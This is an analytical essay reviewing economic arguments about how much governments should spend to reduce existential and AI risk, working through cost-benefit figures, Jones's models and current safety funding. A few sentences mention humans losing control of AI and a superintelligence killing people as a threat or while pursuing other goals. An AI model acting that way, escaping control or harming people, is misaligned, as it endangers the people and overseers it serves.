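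Ord's last worry about the numbers was that officials usually frown on spending hundreds of billions of dollars based on educated guesses. Thornley replied that a speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, provided it is unbiased. But the estimates for proposed measures may well be biased, because people propose the measures that look most effective, and those will often be the ones whose effects they have overestimated.

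### Why a policy for all future people would ask too much

The interests of people alive today already justify doing a lot to reduce the risk, and Shulman and Thornley think that adding the interests of everyone who might live later would go too far. The best-known argument for longtermism is that an enormous number of people may live in the future, their lives will probably be good, and a world with more good lives is better. By this argument, extinction would be so great a loss that almost any sacrifice would be worth making to reduce its probability slightly.

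Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 330 American lives on average, worth about $3.9 billion at $11.8 million each. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 trillion people would live in the future if humanity survived, and that the government valued their lives at the same rate. The same cut would then be worth $118 trillion, or about four years of American GDP. Many longtermists would consider 10 trillion low.

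A government that took this seriously could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on risky technologies, including those that pose only very small risks. It could build underground colonies whose residents would live permanently cut off from the world, ready to rebuild civilization. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut spending on services such as Social Security, medical care and parks. It might also regulate new technology so cautiously that people alive today would miss out on cures for their diseases. Shulman and Thornley argue that no democratic government could adopt such a policy and keep it, because most citizens don't care enough about the existence of future generations.

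For the same reason, they warn against a shortcut they find in Jason Matheny's 2007 paper, which is to count future lives when calculating a measure's cost per life saved, then compare that cost with the threshold agencies use for present lives. Counting future lives can make almost any measure look extremely cheap, so this comparison would lead governments to fund far more than their citizens would accept.

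They also think the extra sacrifice would achieve little, because the most effective measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and measures tend to make each other less useful. In one of their examples, there is a 10% chance that an engineered virus starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and an early-warning network would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding safer research once the network exists removes only 0.25.

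This is a sensible reason to expect diminishing returns, although the illustration doesn't show how steep they are. If extinction would be as bad as the best-known argument implies, a committed longtermist should still favor enormous sacrifices to reduce the small remaining risk, but voters won't agree to them.

Ord rejected the claim that longtermism leads to such extremes. One can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits on what a government may force anyone to give up, just as one can value foreigners equally without wanting to give them most of the national income. Some people also find extinction especially bad for reasons that don't involve adding up future lives. They might feel bound by a partnership between generations that goes back thousands of years, and not want their generation to break it. Ord proposed that the world increase its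 spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, to more than it spends on ice cream, with 1% of world output as a possible long-term target.

Thornley conceded that many longtermist arguments don't overshoot. He had meant only the best-known one, and he objected to the others because a government can't use them to work out how much a measure must reduce risk per billion dollars to be worth funding. This is fair, since Ord did not derive the 1% from anything, but it is a much weaker criticism than the original. Ord's 1% would be about seven times the share of output that the American package requires, which is a lot more money but hardly an extreme sacrifice.

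### Paying for what the living want for others

A refuge for rebuilding civilization would probably save too few living people to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, so the case for it depends on how much people would pay for it out of altruism. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argued in 2017 that agencies should count what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. Shulman and Thornley apply this idea to refuges and other pure longtermist goods.

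There are precedents for counting the value people place on things they may never use themselves. When the Justice Department analyzed a rule on access to public buildings, it noted that the benefits would justify the costs even if people who don't use wheelchairs would pay only pennies on average for others to have access. In 1989 a federal appeals court rejected the Interior Department's way of measuring environmental damage because it left out the value people place on wilderness they may never visit.

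One objection is that counting altruism can inflate benefits. Citizens who care about each other care about their neighbors' tax bills as well as their safety, so an analyst who counts only the concern for safety will recommend too much spending. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations won't pay for the refuges we build, so concern for them brings no hidden cost to offset the benefit. That is right about future people, but the objection still applies to concern among the taxpayers who share the cost today. Another objection is that charities, rather than governments, should act on people's moral commitments. But someone may be willing to contribute to a refuge only if millions of others do too, and governments can guarantee that while charities can't.

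If Americans would pay an average of $5 each a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on such goods. This would add only about 4% to the main package's $40 billion annual cost, but it is more than the $1 billion a year set aside for AI, and Shulman and Thornley say it would pay for extensive refuges. The $5 is an assumption, and surveys would have to measure what people would really pay. Shulman and Thornley propose that longtermists try to persuade people to pay more, and that governments then spend whatever the public is willing to give.

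### Persuading officials and persuading voters

Ord thought cost-benefit analysis was a weak way to argue in politics. In his view, it may influence civil servants who have to apply such tests, but it has little effect on politicians or voters, many of whom find it boring or even repellent. Thornley answered that he and Shulman were proposing a criterion for what governments should fund, and that campaigners could use other reasons, including longtermist ones, to get the funding approved. Ord was more sympathetic to this version and suggested their views were similar.

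The distinction is useful, but it doesn't explain why voters would need persuading of something already in their interest. Shulman and Thornley's explanation is that few people appreciate how likely a catastrophe is, and that anyone who campaigns for safety bears much of the burden but gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Politicians have little to gain either. This is a familiar problem with public goods, and it makes low spending poor evidence that people place little value on their lives. It is also possible that many voters have heard the estimates and don't believe them.

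### May governments stop at the living?

A government that counts only its present citizens and leaves out future people is making a moral choice that philosophers disagree about, even if its accounting looks neutral. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) explore an opposing view, "institutional longtermism", which holds that we should give significant weight to very long-term effects when we evaluate institutions. They argue that the standard case for longtermism may be stronger for institutions than for individuals.

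One reply is that a democratic government gets its authority from its citizens. A private person may give most of their income to protect the far future, but a minister who taxes people for that purpose over their objections needs a justification they could accept. Shulman and Thornley say that longtermists have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences, and should commit themselves to the limits set by cost-benefit analysis and altruistic willingness to pay. They also think this would be good strategy. If the public suspects that longtermists would sacrifice the living once in power, it will keep them out of power, and both present and future people will be less protected than they could have been.

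Ord objected that representatives don't only follow public opinion. He said that people admire leaders who saw that something was wrong before most voters did, and gave the ending of slavery as an example. He agreed that a government can't keep up a policy that voters hate, but denied that asking it to consider future people is undemocratic. Thornley had no objection to advocacy on their behalf, but thought it would be wrong, as well as impractical, for a government to spend far more than living people are willing to pay. When Ord described a $10 million policy that would save only a tenth of a life on average, Thornley agreed that this would be wasteful but not undemocratic. Thornley's objection applies only when the excess spending is large both in proportion and in total.

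That concession allows governments to do somewhat more for the future than their citizens would choose to pay for. Governments already consider people who can't vote for them. American agencies under Biden counted the harm that carbon emissions do to people in other countries, and Shulman and Thornley cite this as a reason to count foreign lives in catastrophe policy too. Future people can't vote either, so their lack of a vote isn't a sufficient reason to ignore them. A better reason for treating extinction differently is that emissions harm people who will exist in any case, while extinction would prevent people from existing, and many citizens doubt that this wrongs anybody.

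The appeal to democratic authority therefore explains why a government may not impose huge costs on unwilling citizens for the sake of people who may never exist, but it doesn't show that a government may spend no more than the value citizens place on their own safety. Shulman and Thornley's case for acting now doesn't depend on such a limit.

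## How much safety spending a selfish population should want

A government can't use Shulman and Thornley's method to set a total safety budget. To do that, it has to work out when another dollar spent on safety stops being worth the consumption given up. Jones attempts this in his spending paper, for AI alone and for a selfish population.

### One person and one danger

In Jones's model a representative person lives through a first period of T years, ten in the baseline. Out of income y, this person spends x on mitigation and consumes the rest, c. At the end of the period AI either kills everyone, with probability δ(x), or the danger passes for good. Spending more lowers δ(x). The person picks the x that maximizes

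u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V,

where u(c) is the welfare from consumption in the first period, V is the welfare of the rest of the person's life if everyone survives, and β shrinks V a little because it comes later.

At the best choice, the last dollar does as much good when spent on safety as it would if the person consumed it:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V.

On the left is the welfare from consuming one more dollar. On the right is the fall in extinction risk that the dollar buys, times the value of surviving. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) · c gives

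s / (1 − s) = η · δ · Ṽ.

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety, and η is the elasticity of risk to spending, meaning the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term, Ṽ = βV / (u′(c) · c), is the value of the person's remaining life measured in years of consumption.

Jones first puts rough lower values into this formula. He assumes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level, that the risk is 1%, and that a remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption. That gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP. He puts question marks beside the first two numbers.

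### Solving the baseline

The elasticity depends on how much people already spend, so a proper answer needs a curve for the risk. Jones uses

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ · e^(−kx),

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of it that money can remove, and k measures how well the money works (Jones writes it as αN). In the baseline δ₀ is 1% and φ is a half, so no amount of money gets the risk below 0.5%. He also assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, which would take the total from 1% to 0.75%. Spread over ten years, a year's GDP is 10% of income, so e^(−0.1k) = 0.5 and k = 6.93.

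Jones's allowance for ten years of aging cuts the value of a life from 180 years of consumption to 135, and discounting at 1% a year reduces that to about 122. He sets the curvature over consumption at 2, which makes a dollar worth 1/(1 − s)² times as much to someone who has already given up a share s of their income. Put together, the condition for the best choice is

e^(6.93s) = 6.93 × 0.5 × 1% × 122 × (1 − s)² = 4.23(1 − s)².

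More spending is worthwhile as long as the right side is larger.

| Share of GDP spent each year, s | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 15.8% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 2.7 |

The two sides meet at 15.8% of GDP a year. By then spending has removed two-thirds of the removable risk, and 0.67% is left.

Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP | Risk left |
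|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

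Better technology can lower the best budget, as the row for 80% shows, because reducing the risk takes less money. The last row drops the assumption that people are selfish. Jones adds a future population the size of today's and values each newborn's life at twice that of a 40-year-old. He describes this as tripling the value of life, but exact tripling gives about 27.4%. His figure of 29.5% fits if he reduced the value of living people's lives to account for ten years of aging but kept the newborns' lives at full value.

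He also ran 10 million simulations with random parameters, drawing the risk evenly from 0% to 2% and the removable fraction from 0 to 1. The best share of GDP to spend on safety averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he drew the risk from 0% to 10% instead, the average rose to 20.7%. These averages depend on the ranges he chose. Each run also assumes that the person choosing the budget knows the true parameters, so 8.1% is not the best budget for someone who doesn't know them.

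The best level of spending was zero in the runs where even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. When s is zero, the left side of the equation is 1, so spending nothing is best whenever the right side is below 1. In the baseline the right side is 4.23, so the first dollar buys $4.23 worth of safety. With the other inputs at their baseline values, a selfish population should spend nothing if the risk is below about 0.24%, if money can remove less than about 12% of the risk, or if the VSL is below about $2.4 million.

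### A missing factor of ten

The 15.8% doesn't fit Jones's own inputs. Someone who consumes $56,000 a year would give up about $8,850 a year, or $88,500 over the decade, to lower their risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At the $7.5 million Jones uses for a life ten years from now, that reduction is worth $25,000, so a selfish person would not pay $88,500 for it.

The cause is a mismatch of units. Jones counts all ten years of spending when he works out how far the risk falls. But he measures the value of life in single years of consumption, even though the first period lasts ten years, so he counts only one year of the person's sacrifice. He avoids this mistake in his introduction, where he spreads the $100,000 payment over two decades and gets roughly 5% of GDP a year. In his model, with the danger 20 years away, the recommended spending is 10.2% a year, even though no amount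 of spending can remove half of the risk. Jones kept the same equation in lecture slides from August 2025.

Charging for all ten years cuts the value of the safety bought by the first dollar from $4.23 to 42 cents, so the best baseline budget is zero. The best budget also falls to zero in every other row of the table except the one with a future generation, where it falls to about 4.9%. The rough bound of 1.8% becomes 0.18% a year.

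Jones chose a 1% risk to be conservative, though, and the benefit rises in proportion to the risk.

| Extinction risk over the decade | Jones's equation | With all ten years of lost consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 3% | 27.4% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

So his main estimate still holds for a population that faces a 10% risk, and even a 5% risk would justify spending more than 8% of GDP. Those risks were the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that he cites, though the survey covered more than extinction and didn't ask about the risk within a single decade. If the risk over the next ten years is around 1%, the model doesn't justify spending several percent of GDP under this assumption about how much spending reduces risk.

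### What a dollar of safety buys

The zeros in that table depend on a pessimistic assumption about how much risk spending can remove. In the baseline, spending a full year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. Among 340 million Americans, that saves 850,000 lives on average, at around $34 million each. Jones has no data to support this rate, and in his simulations spending a year's GDP removes anywhere from none to 99% of the removable risk.

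It is easier to work out how much a given budget would have to reduce the risk to be worth spending. In the August slides Jones calls $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP, "straightforward to justify". If the United States spent that much every year for ten years, the total would be $1 trillion. With each life valued at $7.5 million, and with his discounting, that would be worth spending if it lowered extinction risk by about 0.043 percentage points, or 1 in 2,300. That means removing about 4% of a 1% risk, or less than 1% of a 5% risk. On the baseline curve, $1 trillion lowers a 1% risk by only about 0.012 points, which is not enough. But on that curve the first trillion dollars reduces risk hardly more than the tenth, whereas a sensible program would start with whatever works best.

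Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces hazard. It is hard to see how anyone could at present. Researchers can measure whether a training method makes a model deceive its users less often, but they have no way to calculate how much that changes the chance of extinction.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) estimates how productive safety research is from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, humans have a 75% chance of losing control of AI if development races ahead at full speed, and a 40% chance under a stricter regime. Gan treats the stricter regime as a 12-month pause and fits the productivity to match. He also assumes steeply diminishing returns, so that doubling a laboratory's safety computing from 5% to 10%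 of its total raises the rate of learning by only about a fifth. Even so, in his model, a rule that moves computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the risk from 75% to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of their AI services over 18 months.

If that were even roughly true, safety spending would be much more cost-effective than in Jones's baseline. But Gan says these results are implications of the forecasters' judgments, not estimates, and the fitted pause is already based on the assumption that safety research is productive.

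There is a little direct evidence that money can buy research quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude worked on a safety research problem. They closed 97% of a performance gap using about $18,000 of computing, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, says it was slow to act on the view that more capable AI raises the returns to technical safety work. However, the experiment was Anthropic's own demonstration on one task, and closing that gap may have little to do with controlling a much more capable system.

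At the other extreme, the view in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) implies that research could remove little of the danger, which corresponds to a low φ in Jones's model. A low φ would be a strong reason not to spend on alignment research in particular. But money can also pay for guarding against misuse or enforcing limits on development, so φ for all mitigation could still be high.

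Jones's representative person fixes a ten-year budget in advance, but governments could spend a few billion dollars, see which methods still work on stronger models, and then decide whether to spend more. But they may learn too slowly if the danger comes within the decade.

### If the only thing that works is slowing down

The economist Joshua Gans heard Jones present the argument at a conference and doubted that $100 billion could buy what Jones wanted. He thinks that the only known way to deal with superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable.

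Slowing AI development would change the model as well as the budget, because people would give up growth and medicine while they wait. Jones takes income as given, so he leaves out this loss. His slides do list slowing down as a possible strategy, along with concentrating on narrow AI for uses such as medical research.

Events since then have made Gans's prediction look less certain, though hardly refuted. Gan reports that Anthropic, in the registration statement for its share offering, describes delaying releases so that safety measures could keep pace. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow down. Neither amounts to the dramatic slowdown Gans had in mind.

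He also argues that the risk itself is low. People worry that a superintelligence would kill us because we threaten its existence, but he says we would have no reason to threaten something so valuable unless it stopped being useful.

That isn't very reassuring, because people can value AI in general and still shut down a particular system. Companies already replace their models with newer ones. The argument also covers only one motive, and a system could kill people while pursuing some other goal, without treating them as a threat. Gans does think AI risk is serious, and he expects malicious people to do harm with AI before any superintelligence decides whether it needs us. Jones includes the danger from such people in his extinction risk, so spending to stop them belongs in the same budget.

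### Who would pay

Jones's model contains only one representative person, so nobody can free-ride. Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that Jones never says who would do the spending. The natural candidate is a national government, but its taxpayers would be paying to protect everyone on Earth. With road safety and Covid-19 vaccines, by contrast, a country can keep most of the benefits for its own citizens.

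Chevalier, an economist at Yale, uses asteroids to find out what governments do in that position. She puts the chance of an impact fatal to the United States, or to a large part of it, at 2.4 in a million a year. She guesses that NASA's planetary defense program has permanently halved it, for a generously estimated $3 billion. Over ten years the program therefore lowered the risk by 1.2 in 100,000, and

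$3 billion ÷ (0.000012 × 340 million people) ≈ $0.75 million per life.

That is a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model. If Americans valued their lives at this rate when facing extinction, the corrected version of his equation would put optimal spending on AI safety at zero unless the risk were above about 24%.

Her figure is probably too low, even as a description of what NASA paid. About 40% of the risk she counts comes from smaller asteroids that could destroy a city, and she treats each of those as if it killed every American. Without them, the cost is about $1.2 million a life. NASA may also have been willing to pay more than it did, as buyers often are. The low price shows a low valuation only if NASA could have bought much more protection at the same rate and chose not to. Chevalier assumes constant returns for this reason, and says the implied value would be higher if returns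 diminish.

She cites a 2023 Pew survey in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not defend against asteroids, and she doesn't conclude that people care little about extinction. Her other explanation is that the public finds small probabilities hard to judge and so puts little pressure on politicians. AI risk should be even harder to judge, because nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe the way astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit.

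The best reply to the point about free-riding is that Jones counts only American lives. If a dollar spent on safety is worth more than a dollar to Americans alone, the benefit to everyone else is no reason for them to spend less. This reply works for a large, rich country, but a small one faces the problem Ord raised for Britain. At a 5% risk, the first dollar returns about $2.10 to Americans in the corrected model, but only 21 cents to an equally rich country with a tenth as many people. Even a large country may put off spending if it expects others to pay.

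Chevalier has a deeper worry about countries that limit AI development instead of funding research. Others, especially poorer countries with more to gain from quick growth, might then speed up, leaving the world no safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, arguing that the United States and China are rationally keeping safety work to a minimum because each fears the other will develop advanced AI first. Its evidence is mostly that AI companies have closed safety teams, which is better evidence about companies than about governments. The argument is also much weaker for research that anyone can use, because a method for making AI systems safer doesn't slow down the country that paid for it unless using the method takes substantial resources.

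Within a country, a government would still have to decide whose resources to take. Jones asks whether it should tax the chips that run AI and spend the money on safety research. In Gan's model, the computing power for extra safety work can come from serving customers or from research on more capable AI. Which option sacrifices less depends partly on how much a laboratory already spends on capability research. In Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its 2026 computing costs are for something other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that, on those figures, the computing power for extra safety work should come from capability research.

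### The same money in poor countries

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), a post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), presented Jones's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter answered that the charities GiveWell recommends save a life in the developing world for about $5,000. That is 2,000 times cheaper than Jones's $10 million and far more certain.

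Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but replied that Jones was writing for policymakers, who already use the VSL and count mainly their own citizens. This describes the paper fairly, and it fully answers the objection in the selfish case, since a malaria net in another country doesn't make a selfish American any safer. The same objection would apply to every seat belt and smoke detector in the United States.

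The argument for funding charities instead has much more force for anyone who counts all living people equally. At $5,000 a life, charities could save 20 million people with $100 billion. To save as many of the 8 billion people now alive, the same sum spent on AI safety would have to lower extinction risk by 0.25 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, a reduction that large takes a whole year of American GDP. Even on Shulman and Thornley's more hopeful figures, preventing catastrophes costs about $80,000 a life, 16 times as much as the charities.

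Charities could not spend $100 billion at that price for long, as the commenter partly concedes by mentioning bottlenecks. The first few billion dollars of AI safety work may also be much more effective than the average. To match the charities, $1 billion of safety work would have to lower extinction risk by 1 in 40,000. Someone who expects a smaller reduction and gives no weight to future generations should prefer the malaria nets.

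### What the world spends now

Impatient_Longtermist estimates that the world spent just over $100 million on AI safety in 2024. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), say this spending is close to zero percent of GDP and call the underinvestment "colossal".

Spending has grown quickly since. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of philanthropic funders, gives figures for 2025 that add up to about $550 million, of which $400 million came from Coefficient Giving. Its projections for 2026 add up to nearly $1.8 billion. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some of the money appears twice because funders give to each other. The 2024 estimate may also have covered fewer kinds of work, so the true growth is probably smaller than these numbers suggest.

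Philanthropy is only part of AI safety spending. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up institutes and programs. It also finds that investors have put about $268 million into safety startups.

Safety spending at AI companies is harder to measure. Anthropic began to publish how it divides its computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that safety took about 6% of the computing power used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026. The share was 12% for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because, when work helped safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work.

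Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Six percent of that is about $360 million, or roughly $700 million a year. This estimate is crude because it extrapolates from one week to a year and leaves out salaries. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the company's draft prospectus doesn't disclose what it spends on safety research, and calls the returns on that spending unclear.

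Suppose that governments now spend as much on safety as philanthropists, and that all the AI companies together spend ten times as much as Anthropic. The total would be about $11 billion a year, or 0.04% of American GDP. Jones recommends 1% of GDP in most of his cases, so spending would fall short by a factor of about 27 instead of thousands. It would also be a ninth of the $100 billion he finds easy to justify.

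It isn't obvious what a much larger safety budget would buy at first. Some researchers have called for AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety and ethical use. For Anthropic, that would mean about $4 billion of computing a year. A $100 billion-a-year program would cost more than five times the company's entire computing bill, including the computing used to serve customers, and would need many more trained researchers than the field has. Even a population that should want to spend that much would have to build up to it over several years.

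## How longer life raises the risk worth accepting

The gains from AI barely matter in Jones's spending model but are central to *The A.I. Dilemma* (later published in *American Economic Review: Insights* as Jones 2024). In its main model, society can take a one-time gamble on AI. If society survives, people get richer faster and may also live longer. Jones finds that longer life justifies a great deal of risk, while the extra wealth justifies little unless γ, the curvature of utility over consumption, is close to 1.

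### Why even infinite wealth is worth little risk

Jones sets the average American's present consumption to 1. When γ is 2, his welfare function is u(c) = 7 − 1/c, which gives the average American a welfare of 6 today. Doubling consumption would raise welfare to 6.5, and multiplying it by ten would raise welfare to 6.9, but the function is bounded, so no amount of consumption could raise welfare above 7. Infinite wealth would therefore make each year of life only a sixth better than it is now, or a twelfth better if γ is 3.

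This ceiling is why, with γ at 2, no rise in consumption could make up for a risk of death above 1 in 7, or 14%. In the main model the limit is half that, because consumption grows by 2% a year even without AI, doubling every 35 years. People would approach the ceiling anyway, and AI only gets them there sooner. The ceiling is also why Jones told SIEPR that growth of 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity", meaning a moment when growth becomes infinite.

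When γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and concentrates on values of γ above 1.

In his simplest model, how long society should run AI depends heavily on γ. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction each year, society should run it for 40 years when γ is 1. That carries a one-in-three chance of killing everyone and makes people 55 times richer if they survive. When γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

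### How firm is the ceiling?

The evidence about γ conflicts. *The Economics of p(doom)* argues for 1.5 because most estimates of people's risk aversion are above 1. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gets a much lower value in his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* from studies suggesting that the VSL rises by 0.5% to 1% when income rises by 1%. In Jones's function that percentage equals γ plus one-sixth, so γ should be between about 0.3 and 0.8. If γ were 2, the VSL would rise by more than 2% for every 1% rise in income.

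The top of Lashkari's range matches the proportional rule that HHS uses. In Jones's formula, this rule sets γ to five-sixths and removes the ceiling. Growth of 10% a year would then justify an extinction risk of 80%, even if people lived no longer.

The 80% isn't a serious estimate of what people would accept, because studies of the VSL compare people whose incomes differ by a few multiples and can't show how much better life would be at a thousand times today's income. But the studies do show that Jones's low cut-offs for wealth depend on a curve that fits the VSL evidence poorly.

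Houlden (2024) mentions another doubt about the ceiling, raised by the economist Philip Trammell, in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that summarizes and extends Jones's paper. A thousand years ago, unlimited money could not have bought modern medicines or electronics. If new products keep making it possible to live better, the ceiling rises over time, and AI might raise it faster.

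*The Economics of p(doom)* arrives at much lower cut-offs than Jones, even though it assumes faster growth. With γ at 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year, its planner accepts a risk of no more than 0.28%. (The text gives this as 0.0028%, but the table shows a probability of 0.0028.) Most of the difference comes from the higher value it places on life. Its tables imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. A year of life is then worth around 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones. Using Jones's value of six, the same case gives a cut-off of about 16%.

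### Adding longer life

Jones represents longer life as a fall in the mortality hazard from 1% a year to 0.5%. He assumes the same hazard at every age, so life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200. With present consumption equal to 1, welfare per person alive at the start is

U = ū / (r + m) − 1 / [(γ − 1) · (r + m + (γ − 1)g)],

where ū is the ceiling on welfare, m is the mortality hazard, g is the growth rate of consumption and r is the rate of pure time preference minus the birth rate, which Jones sets at 1%. The first part is the welfare people would have if they lived at the ceiling all their lives. The second part subtracts what they miss by not being infinitely rich. With γ at 2, the three cases are:

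- without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325
- with AI that only raises growth to 10%: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7
- with AI that also halves mortality: 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458.

These numbers are in years of present consumption. At Jones's $40,000 a year, a life without AI is worth $13 million, close to the figures American agencies now use.

Launching AI is worthwhile if (1 − δ) times welfare with AI is greater than welfare without it, where δ is the extinction risk. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9% if AI only raises growth, and 1 − 325/458 = 29% if people also live longer.

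| γ | 10% growth only | Infinite consumption only | Longer life, ordinary 2% growth | Longer life and 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 28% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 26% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 25% | 26.5% |

Jones reports all of these cut-offs except those for longer life with ordinary growth, which follow from the same formula. When γ is 2 or more, longer life accounts for nearly all of the risk worth accepting. An AI that cured diseases without speeding up economic growth would still justify a risk of about one in four, and that figure would depend little on γ.

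Jones explains the difference by saying that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Extra money becomes less valuable as people approach the ceiling, but an extra year of life brings a full year's welfare. The Markus' Academy (2023) summary of his lecture describes the choice as "lives vs lives" rather than lives against consumption.

For a selfish person, it makes no difference whether death comes from cancer or from AI. Suppose AI halved ordinary mortality to 0.5% a year but created a permanent extinction risk of 0.5% a year. The total would still be about 1%, so life expectancy would not rise, and the highest one-time risk worth accepting at launch would fall back to 4.9%.

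The VSL also affects the cut-off much less once longer life is included. If a year of life were worth 12 years of consumption instead of six, the cut-off for growth alone would fall from 4.9% to 2.6%, because people would be risking something more valuable for the same money. With longer life included, it would fall only from 29% to 27%, because people who value their lives more have more to lose from extinction but also gain more from living longer.

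Jones discounts later years of life only for time preference. Apart from that, he values a person's 150th year as much as their 50th. Under this assumption, someone with no time preference and constant welfare would accept a 50% risk to double their lifespan. If the value of a life instead rose with the square root of its length, they would accept 29%.

### Is this a model of people alive today?

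Births and time preference affect the formula only through r, so every cut-off in the table also applies to a selfish population with no births and a time preference of 1%, although Jones doesn't point this out.

The argument from longer life applies better to people alive today than to Jones's planner, who also counts people born after the launch. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare an individual with a dynasty, a family line that cares equally about all its members, including those not yet born. The individual discounts the future for the risks of both ordinary death and extinction. The dynasty can replace members who die, so if births match deaths, it discounts only for the risk of extinction.

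A dynasty of constant size gains nothing from lower mortality if births fall by the same amount, because the same number of members are alive at each date. Likewise, if births fell along with deaths after the launch, the highest risk Jones's planner would accept would drop from 29% to 4.9%, the figure for growth alone. Jones avoids this by holding the birth rate constant. People already alive would gain from lower mortality even if births fell, because they value their own extra century of life and a newborn relative wouldn't replace it.

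For them, the 1% rate of time preference is the assumption that matters. The next table varies only that rate, keeping γ at 2 and assuming no births.

| Time preference of people now alive | Cut-off for 10% growth only | Cut-off with longer life too |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5% | 52% |
| 0.1% (Stern's rate for climate policy) | 3.7% | 48% |
| 1% (Jones) | 4.9% | 29% |
| 1.5% (Nordhaus's rate) | 5.2% | 25% |
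| 3% | 5.7% | 18% |
| 33% (average in experiments) | 2.8% | 4.2% |

The extra years come at the end of a long life, so impatient people care little about them. At a discount rate of 3%, the cut-off falls from 29% to 18%. The last row uses an average that Growiec and Prettner cite from a review of experiments. Those experiments mostly measure how people trade smaller rewards now for larger ones later, which is weak evidence about what they would give up for another century of life. Growiec and Prettner say economists usually use about 5% in models of the whole economy. None of this evidence supports 1% in particular, and most of it suggests that people are less patient than Jones assumes, which would lower the cut-off.

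Jones's assumption that mortality is the same at every age is also unrealistic. It gives everyone an average of 100 more years even without AI, whereas a real 40-year-old has about 40. Adult death rates roughly double with every eight years of age, so halving them would give a 40-year-old the prospects of someone in their early thirties, adding seven or eight years of life. With constant welfare and a 1% time preference, those years would justify a risk of at most about 13%. If AI instead doubled the person's remaining life from 40 years to 80, the maximum would be about 40%. Under Jones's assumption, halving mortality doubles life expectancy, but for real people the doubling would require far more medical progress.

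### Why a patient planner would accept a 90% risk

When AI only makes people richer, Jones finds that a planner who cares more about the future accepts less risk, as longtermists might expect. With γ at 2, lowering r from 1% to −0.45% reduces the cut-off for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. The cut-off approaches zero as the planner stops discounting the future.

When AI also halves mortality, the same change in r raises the cut-off from 30% to 91%. Without AI, the planner's total discount rate is r + m = 0.55% a year, which is like caring about roughly the next 180 years. With AI, the rate is only 0.05%, and the horizon grows to roughly 2,000 years. This makes the future with AI so valuable that even a 9% chance of reaching it seems worth more than the certainty of life without AI.

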